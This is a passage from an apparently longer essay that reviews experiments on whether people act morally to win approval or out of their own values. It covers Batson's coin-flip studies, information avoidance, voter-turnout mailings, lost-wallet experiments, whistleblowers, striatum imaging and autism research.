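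In *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences* (2006), Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber let people opt out of a sharing game, and sharing fell significantly. When they paid people to enter, the total amount shared rose, but those who entered gave less on average, because the payment attracted the people who shared least. This makes sense if many of them shared reluctantly. Someone who would feel obliged to give $1 in the game will enter for $2, while someone who would feel obliged to give $5 will not.

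The people who seem most generous when asked for help may also be among the most eager to avoid being asked. Dana and colleagues cite a 1973 experiment by the psychologist Samuel Gaertner, in which a caller with an African American accent told white Americans that he had dialed the wrong number with his last dime, then asked those who stayed on the line to call a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if they heard the request, but also more likely to hang up before he made it.

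### Flipping a coin in private

In the psychologist Daniel Batson's experiments, each student had to assign two tasks, one with a reward and one without, to herself and another student. The other student would believe that chance had decided, and so would have no reason to blame anyone. Batson offered a coin to anyone who wanted to use it. Among those who flipped it, 85 to 90 percent gave themselves the rewarding task, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected from honest flips. If everyone who won the flip accepted the result, then 70 to 80 percent of those who lost must have taken the rewarding task anyway.

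Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, considered two ways these students could still appear moral to themselves. They might have misperceived what they did, for instance by deciding after the flip that tails meant they got the rewarding task. Or they might have avoided comparing what they did with their own standards. Labeling the coin to show who would get the rewarding task did not stop the cheating, so confusion about the sides can't explain it. But students who flipped the coin while facing a mirror gave themselves the rewarding task only about half the time, as expected from a fair flip. Psychologists use mirrors to make people more aware of themselves, which presumably makes it harder for them to forget their standards.

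In *Moral hypocrisy*, a 2002 follow-up, Batson, Thompson and Chen tested some other explanations. They found no support for the idea that students cheated because they weren't thinking about social standards. Students also rated the morality of their decision afterward on a nine-point scale. Those who cheated on the coin flip rated their decision as more moral, at 5.56 on average, than those who took the rewarding task without flipping, at 3.89.

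*Moral Hypocrisy* (Batson and Collins, 2011) distinguishes moral integrity, in which a person's ultimate goal is to be moral, from moral hypocrisy, in which the goal is to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices of being moral. *Moral masquerades* (Batson, 2008) reports that the experiments produced little evidence of integrity and considerable evidence of hypocrisy.

The mirror result fits this conclusion less well. A mirror adds no observer, yet students who had to look at themselves gave up the reward when they lost the flip, so their standard of fairness had some influence on what they did. But the groups were small, and a mirror is a subtle cue like a picture of eyes, which did not work in larger experiments. The coin may also have helped students look fair to the experimenter, who would learn who got which task but not how the coin had landed.

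### How much ignorance is an excuse

Many researchers have repeated the experiment with the button. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. They found that 40 percent of people avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect someone else. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everyone had it. Vu elsewhere describes this as a fall from 55 to 39 percent.

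People who skip the information may want an excuse, or they may simply not be paying attention. To find out which, Vu and colleagues compared people who chose to look with people who received the information automatically. If people skipped it at random, the two groups should have been equally generous. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, in Scientific American, reports that those who chose to look were 7 percentage points more likely to make the altruistic choice than those who received the information automatically. The researchers conclude that people look partly because they want to do right, and that ignorance gives an excuse to people who want to be selfish.

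These figures give a rough picture of who avoids information. Out of 100 people, 60 look, and about 62 percent of them, or 37 people, choose altruistically. If looking doesn't change anyone's mind, 55 of the 100 would be altruistic once informed, so 18 of those 55, or about a third, avoid the information. Of the 45 who would be selfish in any case, 22, or about half, avoid it.

Avoidance is therefore only moderately selective. This difference does not show that people want an excuse, because someone who intends to take the extra money regardless has no use for the information. The 18 would-be givers account for the fall in altruism, and we cannot tell from the 7-point difference how many of them wanted an excuse and how many were careless.

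Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, designed a control group to test how much people avoid information in order to excuse selfishness. Its members chose between the same payments, but the player's share went to a third person, so they couldn't be selfish and needed no excuse. Between 41 and 55 percent of them still avoided the information, compared with 62 to 72 percent of people whose own money was at stake. Across four studies with 4,626 people, Exley and Kessler estimate that concern for image explains at most 19 to 34 percent of the avoidance. The usual method, which compares the rate of avoidance with the rate of selfishness among informed people, would have put that share above 50 percent in the three studies where they could apply it.

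Even their estimate may be too high. A selfish player has no use for the information when option A always pays her more, but she may as well look when she is dividing money between two other people. Players like her, who simply want the money, could account for part of the gap between the two groups.

Much of the remaining avoidance seems to come from inattention, confusion or laziness. Exley and Kessler changed the payments so that nobody's interests conflicted, then made some people say whether they wanted the information before letting them choose. Requiring this answer reduced avoidance from 47 to 25 percent when the player's own payment was involved and from 45 to 20 percent when it was not. Over 90 percent chose what was better for the other person when the information was in front of them, so they did care about others, but often not enough to check. Larson and Capra used folders that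 also required an explicit choice, and about half of their players still avoided the information, though the sample was too small to give a reliable estimate of the general rate.

Carelessness can't explain everything, however. *Reluctant altruism*, a 2025 review by Vu and Molho, describes a study of recycling machines that refund the deposit on cans and bottles. People recycled less when a machine also offered to donate the deposit to charity. They seem to have been avoiding the choice itself, since a machine couldn't judge them for keeping the money.

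The review also reports an experiment by Molho and colleagues with 7,978 people in 20 countries. Giving people the option to stay ignorant reduced altruistic choices by an average of 20 percentage points, a much larger effect than publishing their decisions online under pseudonyms, which made almost no difference. Publishing decisions under pseudonyms may expose people too little to change their behavior. In a separate experiment in 42 countries, people cooperated more when other participants could see their decisions.

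Molho and colleagues also compared people who are prone to guilt, meaning distress at falling short of their own standards, with people who are prone to shame, meaning distress at losing others' esteem. The guilt-prone were more altruistic in every condition. But their altruism fell more when they could avoid the information, as we would expect if some of them gave to escape guilt and ignorance let them escape it without giving.

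### Rules that apply only when a breach is plain

Spiekermann and Arne Weiss suggest that some people think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain that it would help. A player who accepts this rule doesn't break it by choosing A without looking, so she may not be deceiving herself. Other people seem to share the rule to some extent. Bartling, Engl and Weber found in 2014 that onlookers punished a selfish choice less if the player had not looked, even though they could see that she had chosen not to. Because the excuse works on onlookers, people could also come to use it out of habit in private.

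A player could sincerely hold the rule "don't knowingly treat people unfairly" and still prefer not to know how her choice affects others. She may treat fairness as a limit on how she can make money without wanting fair outcomes for their own sake, just as a man who moves abroad to pay less tax obeys the law without aiming to fund the government. The rule is a moral value of a sort, though less demanding than the one most people would state, and a player who holds it would choose B when informed and avoid the information when she can.

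People also adjust their rules of fairness to suit themselves. In an experiment by the economist James Konow, which Spiekermann describes, both members of each pair stuffed the same number of envelopes, but one arbitrarily received more credit per envelope. That member then divided the pair's earnings and kept 59 percent on average. The same people then divided money between two strangers in the same positions. Although they had nothing to gain, 39 percent of those whose choices fit the theory favored the stranger with the higher credit. People who had not first divided money for themselves split it equally between the strangers.

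Selfishness explains why they adopted the rule, but not why they later applied it to strangers. Some had apparently convinced themselves that higher credit deserved higher pay, though they may instead have wanted to look consistent to the experimenter. In another study that Spiekermann discusses, players could offer another person an equal split of $10, an $8–$2 split in their own favor, or a coin toss between the two. The coin toss seemed fair to 81 percent of the people making offers, but to only 51 percent of those receiving them. The people making offers estimated that 76 percent of receivers would consider it fair. They may have overestimated other people's approval because it suited them to.

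### Whether self-image is a form of approval

The students who took $9 and left were avoiding a stranger's opinion of them, but the students who cheated on Batson's coin flip, and perhaps the people who avoided the recycling machine, seem to have been protecting their opinion of themselves. How much moral conduct counts as approval-seeking depends partly on whether seeking one's own approval is included.

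The best argument for treating self-image as part of approval-seeking is that both can be satisfied in the same ways. A person who wants a fair outcome gains nothing from rigging a coin flip or leaving a folder unopened, but an audience may accept either as an excuse, and so may she. Bénabou and Tirole's equation can use the same terms for both motives, with the giver as her own observer. People also learn to judge themselves partly from how others judge them, so when she judges herself, she may be imagining how a parent or neighbor would judge her. If so, one short goal, "look good to whoever is judging", would explain both her public generosity and her private excuses.

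The opposing argument is that nobody needs an excuse for breaking a rule she does not care about. In Batson's experiments, a student who was indifferent to fairness could have taken the rewarding task without flipping the coin, and some did. Sie (2015) argues that the best explanation of Batson's results is that people care so much about morality that they deceive themselves about their motives. A man worried about his weight may avoid the bathroom scale because he wants to be healthy and the reading upsets him. His avoidance does not mean that he only wants to appear thin to himself. Similarly, guilt may be the ordinary way a moral value influences conduct. A mother who would feel terrible if she neglected her child does not look after the child merely to avoid that feeling.

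Vu and Molho cite a finding that favors this second view. People's personal norms (what they themselves consider right) predicted altruistic behavior in private and in public, while their beliefs about society's standards predicted it only in public. If private conscience were just an imagined audience, we might expect society's standards to predict altruistic behavior in private too, at least among people who imagine a typical member of society watching.

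The simplest approach is to keep self-image separate from approval, which is an attitude that other people hold. Extending the word "approval" to a person's attitude toward herself merges the two, as Mandeville did by calling both pride. It also removes the reason that approval looked simpler than a moral code. The phrase "be approved of by yourself" is short, but it refers to the person's own standards, which are what people ordinarily mean by her moral values.

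A theorist could avoid this by choosing a different audience for each experiment, but each choice makes the explanation longer. The audience would be the stranger for the students who left with $9, the experimenter for those who gave privately, and the self for those who flipped the coin.

Wanting to see oneself as good differs from wanting to do right, because an illusion can satisfy it. By the rough estimate above, about 37 people in 100 look at the information and then make the altruistic choice, while about another 18 would make that choice if informed but don't look. The 37 behave as if they hold the value they would state. For the 18, the value is either too weak to overcome inattention or can be satisfied by not knowing.

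Even a person with a demanding conscience could depend on approval indirectly, if her standards changed whenever the people around her changed their minds. Suppose she moves to a town where everyone admires clever cheating. If she soon cheats in private without guilt, her standards came from her neighbors' opinions. If years later she still feels guilty about cheating, and still checks how her choices would affect others before she makes them, her standards no longer depend on who approves of them. An experimenter could test this on a small scale by telling people that most others consider the selfish choice acceptable, then letting them choose without anyone, including the recipient, ever being able to find out what they chose.

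## Conduct outside the laboratory

People in a laboratory usually know that a researcher will study what they do, and most never expect to see the other participants again. Field experiments can avoid both problems. A voter or a hotel clerk may not know they are in an experiment, and the people who could judge them are neighbors and colleagues whose opinions may matter for years. But the researcher has less control, especially over who people believe might find out what they did.

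### Mailing voters their neighbors' records

In the United States, records of who voted are public, although the vote itself is secret. Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, used these records to test how much turnout depends on who might learn of it. According to J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, the experiment covered 180,002 households before Michigan's August 2006 primary, and 80,003 of them received one of four mailings. All four urged people to do their civic duty and vote. Two also listed voting records and promised to let people know afterward who had voted.

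| Mailing | Turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
| Appeal to civic duty | 31.5% |
| Appeal, with a notice that researchers were studying turnout | 32.2% |
| Appeal, with the household's own voting records | 34.6% |
| Appeal, with the neighbors' voting records as well | 37.8% |

The mailing with the neighbors' records raised turnout by 6.3 points more than the bare appeal did. That difference is about a sixth of the voters in its group, so by number of voters, approval was not the largest motive. But the comparison probably understates the importance of approval, because it measures only the effect of adding one more audience. Other people could learn whether someone had voted even if that person got no mailing, since spouses ask each other and neighbors meet at the polls.

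Each extra vote gained this way cost $1.93, compared with about $20 for a typical canvassing campaign and more than $35 for phone calls.

Rogers, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Social Pressure and Voting*, studied a similar mailing in a much more exciting election, the 2012 vote on whether to remove Wisconsin's governor, Scott Walker. A campaign group picked out 664,020 registered voters who probably opposed Walker and sent the mailing to all but a random 5 percent. About 65 percent of those left out voted anyway, and the mailing raised turnout by only 1.0 percentage point. The wording was somewhat milder than in Michigan, since it did not promise an updated list, but the choice of voters also mattered. The mailing raised turnout by 3.6 points among people with a 40 to 60 percent chance of voting and had almost no effect among those with more than an 80 percent chance. We would expect this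 pattern if approval is one reason among several, because it can then tip the decision only for people whose other reasons are closely balanced.

The Wisconsin group received 2,162 messages about the mailing, roughly one for every 300 households, and those that Rogers and colleagues could read were furious. A regular voter who wanted approval should have enjoyed the publicity. The complaints suggest more of a wish to avoid disapproval, like that of the students who gave up a dollar so that a stranger would never hear of the dictator game. They may also have come from people who simply value their privacy.

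The mailing also raised turnout in the presidential election that November, by about four voters for every ten it had brought to the polls in June. Contacts from Barack Obama's campaign cannot account for this increase. Rogers and colleagues suggest that some people had come to see themselves as voters, or that they remembered their records were public. If the first explanation is right, pressure from neighbors created a self-image that later led people to vote without that pressure.

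### Names on a sign-up sheet

Yoeli and colleagues (2013), in *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment*, worked with a California electric company on a program to prevent blackouts. Volunteers let the company turn down their air conditioning when demand is dangerously high. This benefits everyone on the grid but causes the volunteers some discomfort. The company invited residents of 15 homeowners' associations to sign up on a sheet in a shared space, usually near the mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and unit number, and others asked only for a code. The residents did not know they were in an experiment.

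| Residents | Signed up by code | Signed up by name |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,408 in the main experiment | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| In apartment buildings | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| In row houses and individual homes | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Another 1,005, whose mailings did not mention the public benefit | 6.1% | 8.6% |

Offering people $25 raised sign-ups by only 0.9 points. Yoeli and colleagues estimate that the company would have had to offer $174 to match the effect of names, but this assumes that a payment seven times as large would have seven times the effect.

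About two-thirds of the people who signed by name would apparently not have signed by code. Approval or reputation was therefore the larger motive among volunteers, unlike in the voting experiment. But 91 percent of residents did not volunteer even when their neighbors could see, so for most people neither the neighbors' opinion nor the public benefit was worth the inconvenience. The tripling also started from a small number, so it can sound more impressive than it is. As correlations, assuming groups of equal size, the effects are about 0.12 for the sign-up sheets and 0.09 for the neighbors mailing, both close to the average of 0.077 that Bradley and colleagues found outside the laboratory.

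Names on the sign-up sheet had a larger effect on owners than on renters, who are likely to move away sooner. This fits a desire for the later benefits of a good reputation better than a desire for approval in itself, since a renter's neighbors can also read the sheet. However, only about 20 renters signed up. The named sheets also showed people which of their neighbors had already joined, which may have reassured them that the program was worthwhile.

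Yoeli and colleagues emphasize that names mattered less when the mailing did not describe the program as a public benefit, although the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.098). The last row of the table also shows that twice as many people signed up by code when the mailing did not mention helping others as when it did. If concern for others had moved these anonymous volunteers, mentioning the benefit to others should have attracted more of them. With so few volunteers, this difference could easily be chance, but the experiment offers no sign that an appeal to the common good worked on people whom nobody could identify.

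### Wallets with more money in them

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest experiment on honesty with little or no audience. Research assistants walked into banks, hotels, post offices, museums, police stations and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. They handed an employee a wallet, said they had found it around the corner, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. Each wallet was a transparent card case that held a grocery list, a key and three business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held $13.45 in local currency, adjusted for local prices. The researchers recorded who emailed the owner within 100 days.

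Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money, out of 17,303 wallets in total. They reported wallets with money at a higher rate in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15. Employees there reported 46 percent of the wallets with no money, 61 percent of those with $13.45 and 72 percent of those with $94.15.

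Cohn and colleagues asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading economists to predict the American results. On average, the public predicted that the reporting rate would fall from 73 to 55 percent as the money increased, and the economists predicted a small drop. Only 18 percent of the public and 29 percent of the economists correctly predicted a rise.

To see why the result is surprising, suppose that an employee reports the wallet when

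a·(m + k) + T(m) > m + e

This is a simplified version of Cohn and colleagues' explanation. Here m is the money in the wallet, k is what the key and other contents are worth to the owner, a is the employee's concern for the owner, e is the bother of writing an email, and T(m) is how bad it would feel to be a thief. If a is less than 1, each extra dollar adds more temptation than concern, so if concern were the only motive for reporting, reports would fall as the money rises. For an employee with a = 0.5, going from $13.45 to $94.15 adds $80.70 of temptation but only $40.35 of concern. She will become more inclined to report the wallet only if T rises by more than the $40.35 difference.

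Cohn and colleagues have evidence for both concern for the owner and self-image as motives. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which is useless to anyone but the owner. In surveys, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing when it held more money, while the key made no reliable difference. The researchers conclude that people want to avoid seeing themselves as thieves. On this account, self-image, which matters even without an audience, is the main reason people report wallets more often when they hold more money.

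Ordinary honesty combined with moderate concern for the owner could produce the same rise without any concern for self-image. Some employees may have a firm rule against taking other people's money, which would leave them to choose between writing to the owner and leaving the wallet in a drawer. The temptation m then drops out of the right-hand side, T no longer matters, and the condition becomes a·(m + k) > e. More money makes this easier to satisfy, because the owner has lost more and an email takes no more effort than before.

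A desire for approval could also explain why people are more likely to report a lost wallet when it contains more money. An employee who writes to the owner can expect thanks, and probably warmer thanks for returning $94 than for returning a card case with no money. Most members of the public thought that more money would make people less likely to report a wallet, so returning a full one may also look more admirable. Cohn and colleagues found that people did not expect larger rewards for returning more money, but this does not rule out an expectation of more gratitude. The presence of bystanders or security cameras did not meaningfully change the effect of the money, which is evidence against fear of punishment and, to some extent, against a wish to impress colleagues. It is weaker evidence against a wish for the owner's approval, because the owner is a potential audience in every case.

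### Wallets left in the drawer

The researchers in this experiment counted only emails to the owner as honest behavior, so a wallet kept in a drawer counted as a failure of honesty. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) objected to this after China came out near the bottom of the ranking. They repeated the experiment in ten Chinese cities and also checked whether they could get the wallets back. According to NetEase's *中国人诚信度排名垫底*, a Chinese news article, 27.4 percent of the owners received an email, but the researchers recovered 77.8 percent of the wallets. Yang and colleagues argued that people in more collectivist places tend to keep a lost wallet safe rather than contact the owner.

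Three of the original researchers replied in *A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures* (Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn, 2023). They showed that the result for collectivism within China came from a statistical error. The analysis had included both each city's collectivism and a separate adjustment for each city, so the two carried the same information. When they corrected this, the relationship disappeared, and it did not reappear in any of 4,400 variations of the analysis. They also defended emails as a measure, reporting that employees who wrote to the owner returned everything in 88 percent of cases, compared with 64 percent among those who did not.

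The reply is convincing about collectivism. But the 64 percent also shows that most of the silent employees were not thieves, which matters for judging motive. Money increased the number of emails in the Chinese experiment, as it had in the original, but it did not significantly change how often the researchers got the wallet back. We would expect this if money mainly affects how much trouble honest people take, although with about 500 wallets the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on theft.

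Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China*, put a code on each wallet that let the finder reach the owner through WeChat, an app that Chinese people use far more than email. Finders reported 59.3 percent of these wallets, none of which held money. In the original experiment, finders in China reported 7 percent of wallets without money, but the designs differ too much for a direct comparison. In an online survey by the same team, people suspected a scam more when a wallet was empty than when it held a lot of money. If employees elsewhere thought the same way, then suspicion of scams, rather than conscience, explains some of the increase in reporting when wallets held money.

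Employees had also just watched a stranger hand in a wallet. Ethics Unwrapped's *Lost Wallet Found Honesty* points out that this example may have influenced them, whereas someone who finds a wallet alone on the street has no such example.

### Misdelivered mail and casino chips

In *From the Lab to the Field*, Stoop (2012) ran a dictator game with people who did not know they were in an experiment. Households in a Dutch city received a transparent envelope with cash visible inside, apparently delivered by mistake. They could send it on without giving their names, so they could not expect thanks from the owner. Stoop then ran three more experiments that moved in steps from these households to students in a laboratory. Stoop (2013) reports in the published version that people were about equally generous in all four, whether or not they were students and whether or not they knew about the experiment.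 If generosity in the laboratory were mostly a performance for the researcher, people who did not know they were being studied should have been less generous.

Individuals also behave fairly consistently inside and outside the laboratory. In another pair of studies, people who had given something in a laboratory dictator game were more likely than those who had given nothing to return a misdirected letter containing 10 euros or 20 Swiss francs.

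Winking and Mizer got a very different result in Las Vegas in 2013, when subjects who didn't know they were in an experiment gave a stranger nothing. Robert Kurzban's *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes the method. One assistant stood near a bus stop, talking on the phone. A second approached someone waiting alone, claimed to be late for a ride to the airport, and offered the person $20 in leftover casino chips. In one version, the second assistant also mentioned that the person could split the chips with the stranger on the phone.

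Other people at the same kind of bus stop knew that they were in a study. *Are all dictator game results artifacts*, a LessWrong post, quotes the procedure. They received $20 in real chips, some fake chips, and two envelopes marked "KEEP" and "GIVE", so they could hide how much they gave. Many of them shared. Their choices were at least as private as those of the unwitting subjects, who had the stranger standing nearby, so visibility alone cannot explain the difference. The envelope marked "GIVE" may have worked as a request, or people may have wanted to please the researchers even without getting credit. Guido Biele, a commenter on Decision Science News, made the related objection that the recipient in a laboratory is someone who has also shown up for the experiment, while the recipient at the bus stop was a random stranger with no obvious claim to the chips.

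Stoop's envelopes are evidence that people can be generous without knowing that someone is studying them, even though the bus stop result alone might suggest otherwise. The envelope belonged to somebody else, while the chips were a gift. Most people believe they should return other people's property, and few believe they should share a windfall with a stranger. Both results therefore make sense if people follow the moral rules they would state, and neither fits a general taste for giving money to strangers. The results make equal sense if people do what an imagined observer would approve of, because that observer would hardly blame anyone for keeping the chips.

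### Rich and poor, in public and in private

If people help partly to be seen, those with more to gain from a good reputation, or more to show off, might respond more to an audience. Comparing social classes is one way to look for this. *Social class and prosociality* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of whether people of higher social class help others more. It covers 1,106 effects from 471 studies with 2.34 million people, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), where one of the lead researchers works. One theory predicted that poorer people would help more because they depend on mutual aid, and another that richer people would because they have more to spare.

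Richer people helped slightly more, and the difference was larger in public (r = 0.065) than in private (r = 0.016). If half of all people counted as higher class and half of all people helped, about 53 in 100 higher-class people would help in public, compared with 47 in 100 lower-class people. In private, the figures would be about 51 and 49.

An audience therefore seems to matter more to richer people, but the difference is tiny and may not come from a stronger desire for approval. Public appeals often ask for money, which richer people can more easily give. An earlier paper, *Social Class and Prosocial Behavior*, found in two smaller studies that richer participants were more generous in public than in private, while poorer participants were more generous in private. If that result is right, "people give more when others can see" is false for poorer people even on average, and a learner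 would need a different goal, or at least a different audience, for each group.

James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop used misdelivered envelopes to compare how rich and poor Dutch households behaved when no one appeared to be watching. Rich households returned more of the envelopes. After accounting for the poor's greater need for money and the pressures of poverty, the economists found no difference in how much the two groups cared about others, so judging values from the raw return rates alone would have made the poor seem more selfish than they were.

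### Who might have been watching

None of these experiments shows what people do when they are certain that nobody will ever know. Someone has seen the bank clerk accept the wallet, and the owner may come in to ask about it. A household that keeps someone else's mail may worry that the sender will call, and other family members may have seen the envelope. To judge a person's motive, a researcher would need to know how likely the person thought they were to be found out, but asking would give the experiment away.

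A more basic difficulty is that researchers can only study conduct that leaves a trace, and a person who thinks about it may realize that someone could find the trace. The best field experiments use traces that people are unlikely to consider, such as a unique email address for each wallet. Observation is then unlikely to influence anyone, but the experiments can't rule out the influence of a vague sense that what people do tends to be discovered. Cohn and colleagues could compare wallets handed over with and without bystanders, but they did not assign the bystanders at random, and a clerk who is alone at the counter may work with colleagues on other days.

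Varying the audience avoids part of this problem. Comparing the sign-up sheets shows how much asking for names increased sign-ups, even if the people who signed by code were not completely sure of their privacy. But we still don't know how many of those people would have signed with no audience at all.

### Doing right when people disapprove

We can avoid the problem of hidden audiences by looking at people, such as whistleblowers, who do what they think is right even though a visible audience will think worse of them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17 percent of them to light. Of the employees publicly named, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost important responsibilities.

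Some whistleblowers don't foresee this, and principle is not their only motive. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers, and this often applies in health care. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. Money therefore seems to matter a great deal, but a fair number of employees speak up with little prospect of a reward.

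A defender of the approval hypothesis can answer that whistleblowers want the approval of somebody else, such as journalists, regulators or their families. This is sometimes true. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews from the Nazis. Rescuers had to hide what they did from most of their neighbors, yet the Oliners judged that 52 percent had first acted because of the norms of a group they belonged to, such as a church. Another 37 percent had responded mainly to the victims' distress, and 11 percent had acted on principles of their own. The rescuers gave these accounts decades later, when the world admired them. Following a church's norms is also not the same as wanting its praise, but many of the rescuers did have an audience that approved.

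This answer is suspect because it can be given in every case. Suppose a woman does what she thinks is right in 40 yes-or-no choices. Her colleagues approve of 38 and condemn her for the other two, in which she reports fraud. On the scoring rule described earlier, "do what is right" gets 40 bits of fit and "win my colleagues' approval" gets 30.3, a difference of 9.7 bits before we count description length. The defender could say that she switched to a different audience for those two choices. But specifying which two choices they were takes 9.6 bits, and picking the new audience from eight candidates takes 3 more, so the change adds 12.6 bits of description to gain 9.7 bits of fit.

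Naming one audience for all 40 choices, such as "people who care about fraud", would be simpler, but we would have to identify that audience by its values, and she would give those same values as her own reasons. She may also have sought these people out because she already agreed with them.

If people who defy a majority are seeking the approval of a different audience, they should change their position when that audience changes its mind. Jeannette Rankin, the first woman elected to the United States Congress, voted against entering the First World War in 1917, along with 49 other members of the House. She ran for the Senate the next year and lost. In December 1941, the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, she cast the only vote against declaring war on Japan, which the House approved 388 to 1. Most of the members who had opposed joining the war until then had changed sides. Colleagues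 urged her to abstain, and afterward she hid from an angry crowd in a telephone booth until the police came.

Rankin knew from experience that voting against war could damage her career, and she could have avoided most of the anger by abstaining. She still had admirers among committed pacifists, and she may have hoped that later generations would think better of her. But if she mainly wanted approval, she must have cared more about the opinion of a small group, or of people not yet born, than about that of nearly everyone she knew. She would have been seeking approval specifically from people who agreed with her about war.

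## Evidence from brains, children and clinical groups

More cases like Rankin's would have the same problem, because a distant audience might always approve. Researchers have instead scanned the brains of people expecting approval and studied people who seem to care less about it than most adults do. If people acted morally only to gain approval, those who cared little about it should rarely help anyone without some other reward.

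### Praise and money in the striatum

The striatum is a region deep in the brain that becomes more active when people receive or expect things they want, such as food. Keise Izuma, Daisuke Saito and Norihiro Sadato scanned 19 people for *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2008) and found that gaining a good reputation activated some of the same parts of the striatum as winning money. Saxe and Haushofer note in *For Love or Money* (2008) that another team had found a similar response to status.

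The overlap between the striatum's responses to praise and money suggests that people enjoy a good reputation, but not that they want it for its own sake. Money activates the striatum although people want it mostly for what it buys. A person who valued praise only for the favors it brings might show the same response.

Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2009), in *Processing of the Incentive for Social Approval in the Ventral Striatum*, scanned 23 people as they decided, for each of 78 real charities, whether to donate 500 yen (about $5) or keep the money. Each person went through the list once with nobody watching and once believing that two strangers were watching from the next room. The strangers were actors on a recorded video.

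People donated 33.3 times on average when watched and 31.3 times when not, so the audience accounted for about 6 percent of the donations they made in public. The difference was statistically clear only for charities that people considered moderately important, much as the Wisconsin mailing mainly affected people who might or might not have voted. The 6 percent may be too high for people in general, because the researchers left out five volunteers who had donated almost always or almost never, and an audience can't have changed their choices much. But the experimenters could see every choice, so even the "unwatched" donations weren't fully private. Only one of each person's 156 decisions counted, so each donation cost the donor about 3 yen on average.

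Afterward, 21 of 22 people said that the observers had not influenced them. This fits Simler and Hanson's view that people hide such motives from themselves. But people could easily have overlooked two extra donations out of 78. The researchers had also told everyone to ignore the observers, so anyone who answered yes was admitting that they had not followed this instruction.

Before people chose to donate, activity in the left ventral (lower) striatum was higher if they were being watched. Before they chose to keep the money, it tended to be higher if they weren't, though not significantly. Izuma and colleagues ran their main test for this pattern in areas that were active in both of the situations where they had predicted the most activity, which made the pattern easier to find. They also searched the rest of the brain, without correcting for the number of places they checked, and found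 the pattern in another part of the ventral striatum and in two other regions.

Even if the pattern is real, activity in the same brain region doesn't prove a shared motive. *The role of the striatum in social behavior* reports that the striatum also responds when people give to charity and when they watch someone else succeed. In an earlier experiment that Izuma and colleagues cite, the striatum became more active when a charity received more money through compulsory transfers, for which nobody could take credit. The striatum seems to respond to many things that a person values, including other people's welfare.

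Brain scans are also too coarse to show that approval and money activate the same cells. Each unit of the donation study's images covered a cube of brain tissue 3 millimeters wide, which contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Izuma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show where the brain compares the two rewards, which is necessary to establish that the striatum uses a common scale.

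A better approach is to design the choices so that different motives predict different brain activity. Obeso, Moisa and colleagues (2018) did this in *A causal role for right temporo-parietal junction in signaling moral conflict*. They studied a region near the back of the brain that researchers had linked to altruism, and considered whether it produces the motivation to help, registers conflicts between moral and material values, or represents concern for reputation. They concluded that it signals moral conflict.

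### Autistic adults and an observer

Autism is a developmental condition that often makes it hard to work out what others are thinking. In *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*, Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2011) asked autistic and non-autistic adults to make real donations, alone and in front of an observer. The non-autistic adults donated more when someone was watching. The autistic adults also donated, but they gave UNICEF the same amount whether or not anyone watched, according to Caltech, where the researchers worked. Both groups did better on an attention task in front of an observer, so the autistic adults had noticed the observer.

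The groups had only 10 and 11 members, according to NEJM Clinician, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of the observer on autistic adults. Ralph Adolphs, the senior researcher, nevertheless said that thinking about others' opinions of oneself "seems to be completely lacking in individuals with autism".

A later experiment contradicts that claim. *Reputation management* (2013), which compared 19 autistic adults with 20 non-autistic adults, reports that the autistic adults again gave no more to charity when observed. But the researchers told half of the participants that the observer would receive some of their gifts and could later give them something. In that half, both groups gave the observer more when watched, though the increase was smaller among the autistic adults. The autistic adults could evidently think about their reputations, and they did so when a good one might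 benefit them. This helps separate two motives that usually go together, because they responded to the later benefits of a reputation but not noticeably to a stranger's approval.

Researchers disagree about the reason. The Transmitter's *Peer pressure* reports two possibilities: autistic people may find social acceptance less rewarding, or they may have trouble understanding how others see them. *Audience effects* adds that about 30 percent of autistic people also have social anxiety disorder, which is associated with stronger reactions to an audience. Some autistic people therefore probably care a great deal about approval, so the group is an imperfect test of how people behave when they don't seek it.

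In *Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Hu, Pereira and colleagues (2021) studied both charitable giving and refusals to do wrong. They offered autistic and non-autistic people aged 14 to 25 two kinds of deal. In one, the participant lost a little money and a children's charity gained some. In the other, the participant and an organization that exterminated street animals both gained money. A picture of eyes marked the choices that a person in the control room would see, and a padlock marked the private ones.

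Non-autistic participants made the moral choice slightly more often in public. Their odds of making it rose by 16 percent, which would take someone from 50 percent moral choices to about 54 percent. Autistic participants showed no significant change. They also turned down the tainted money more often than non-autistic participants, and the difference was clearest in private. Hu and colleagues suggest that they were applying a firm rule against serving a bad cause. Approval-seeking can't easily explain why they would keep such a rule more strictly than others, with or without an audience.

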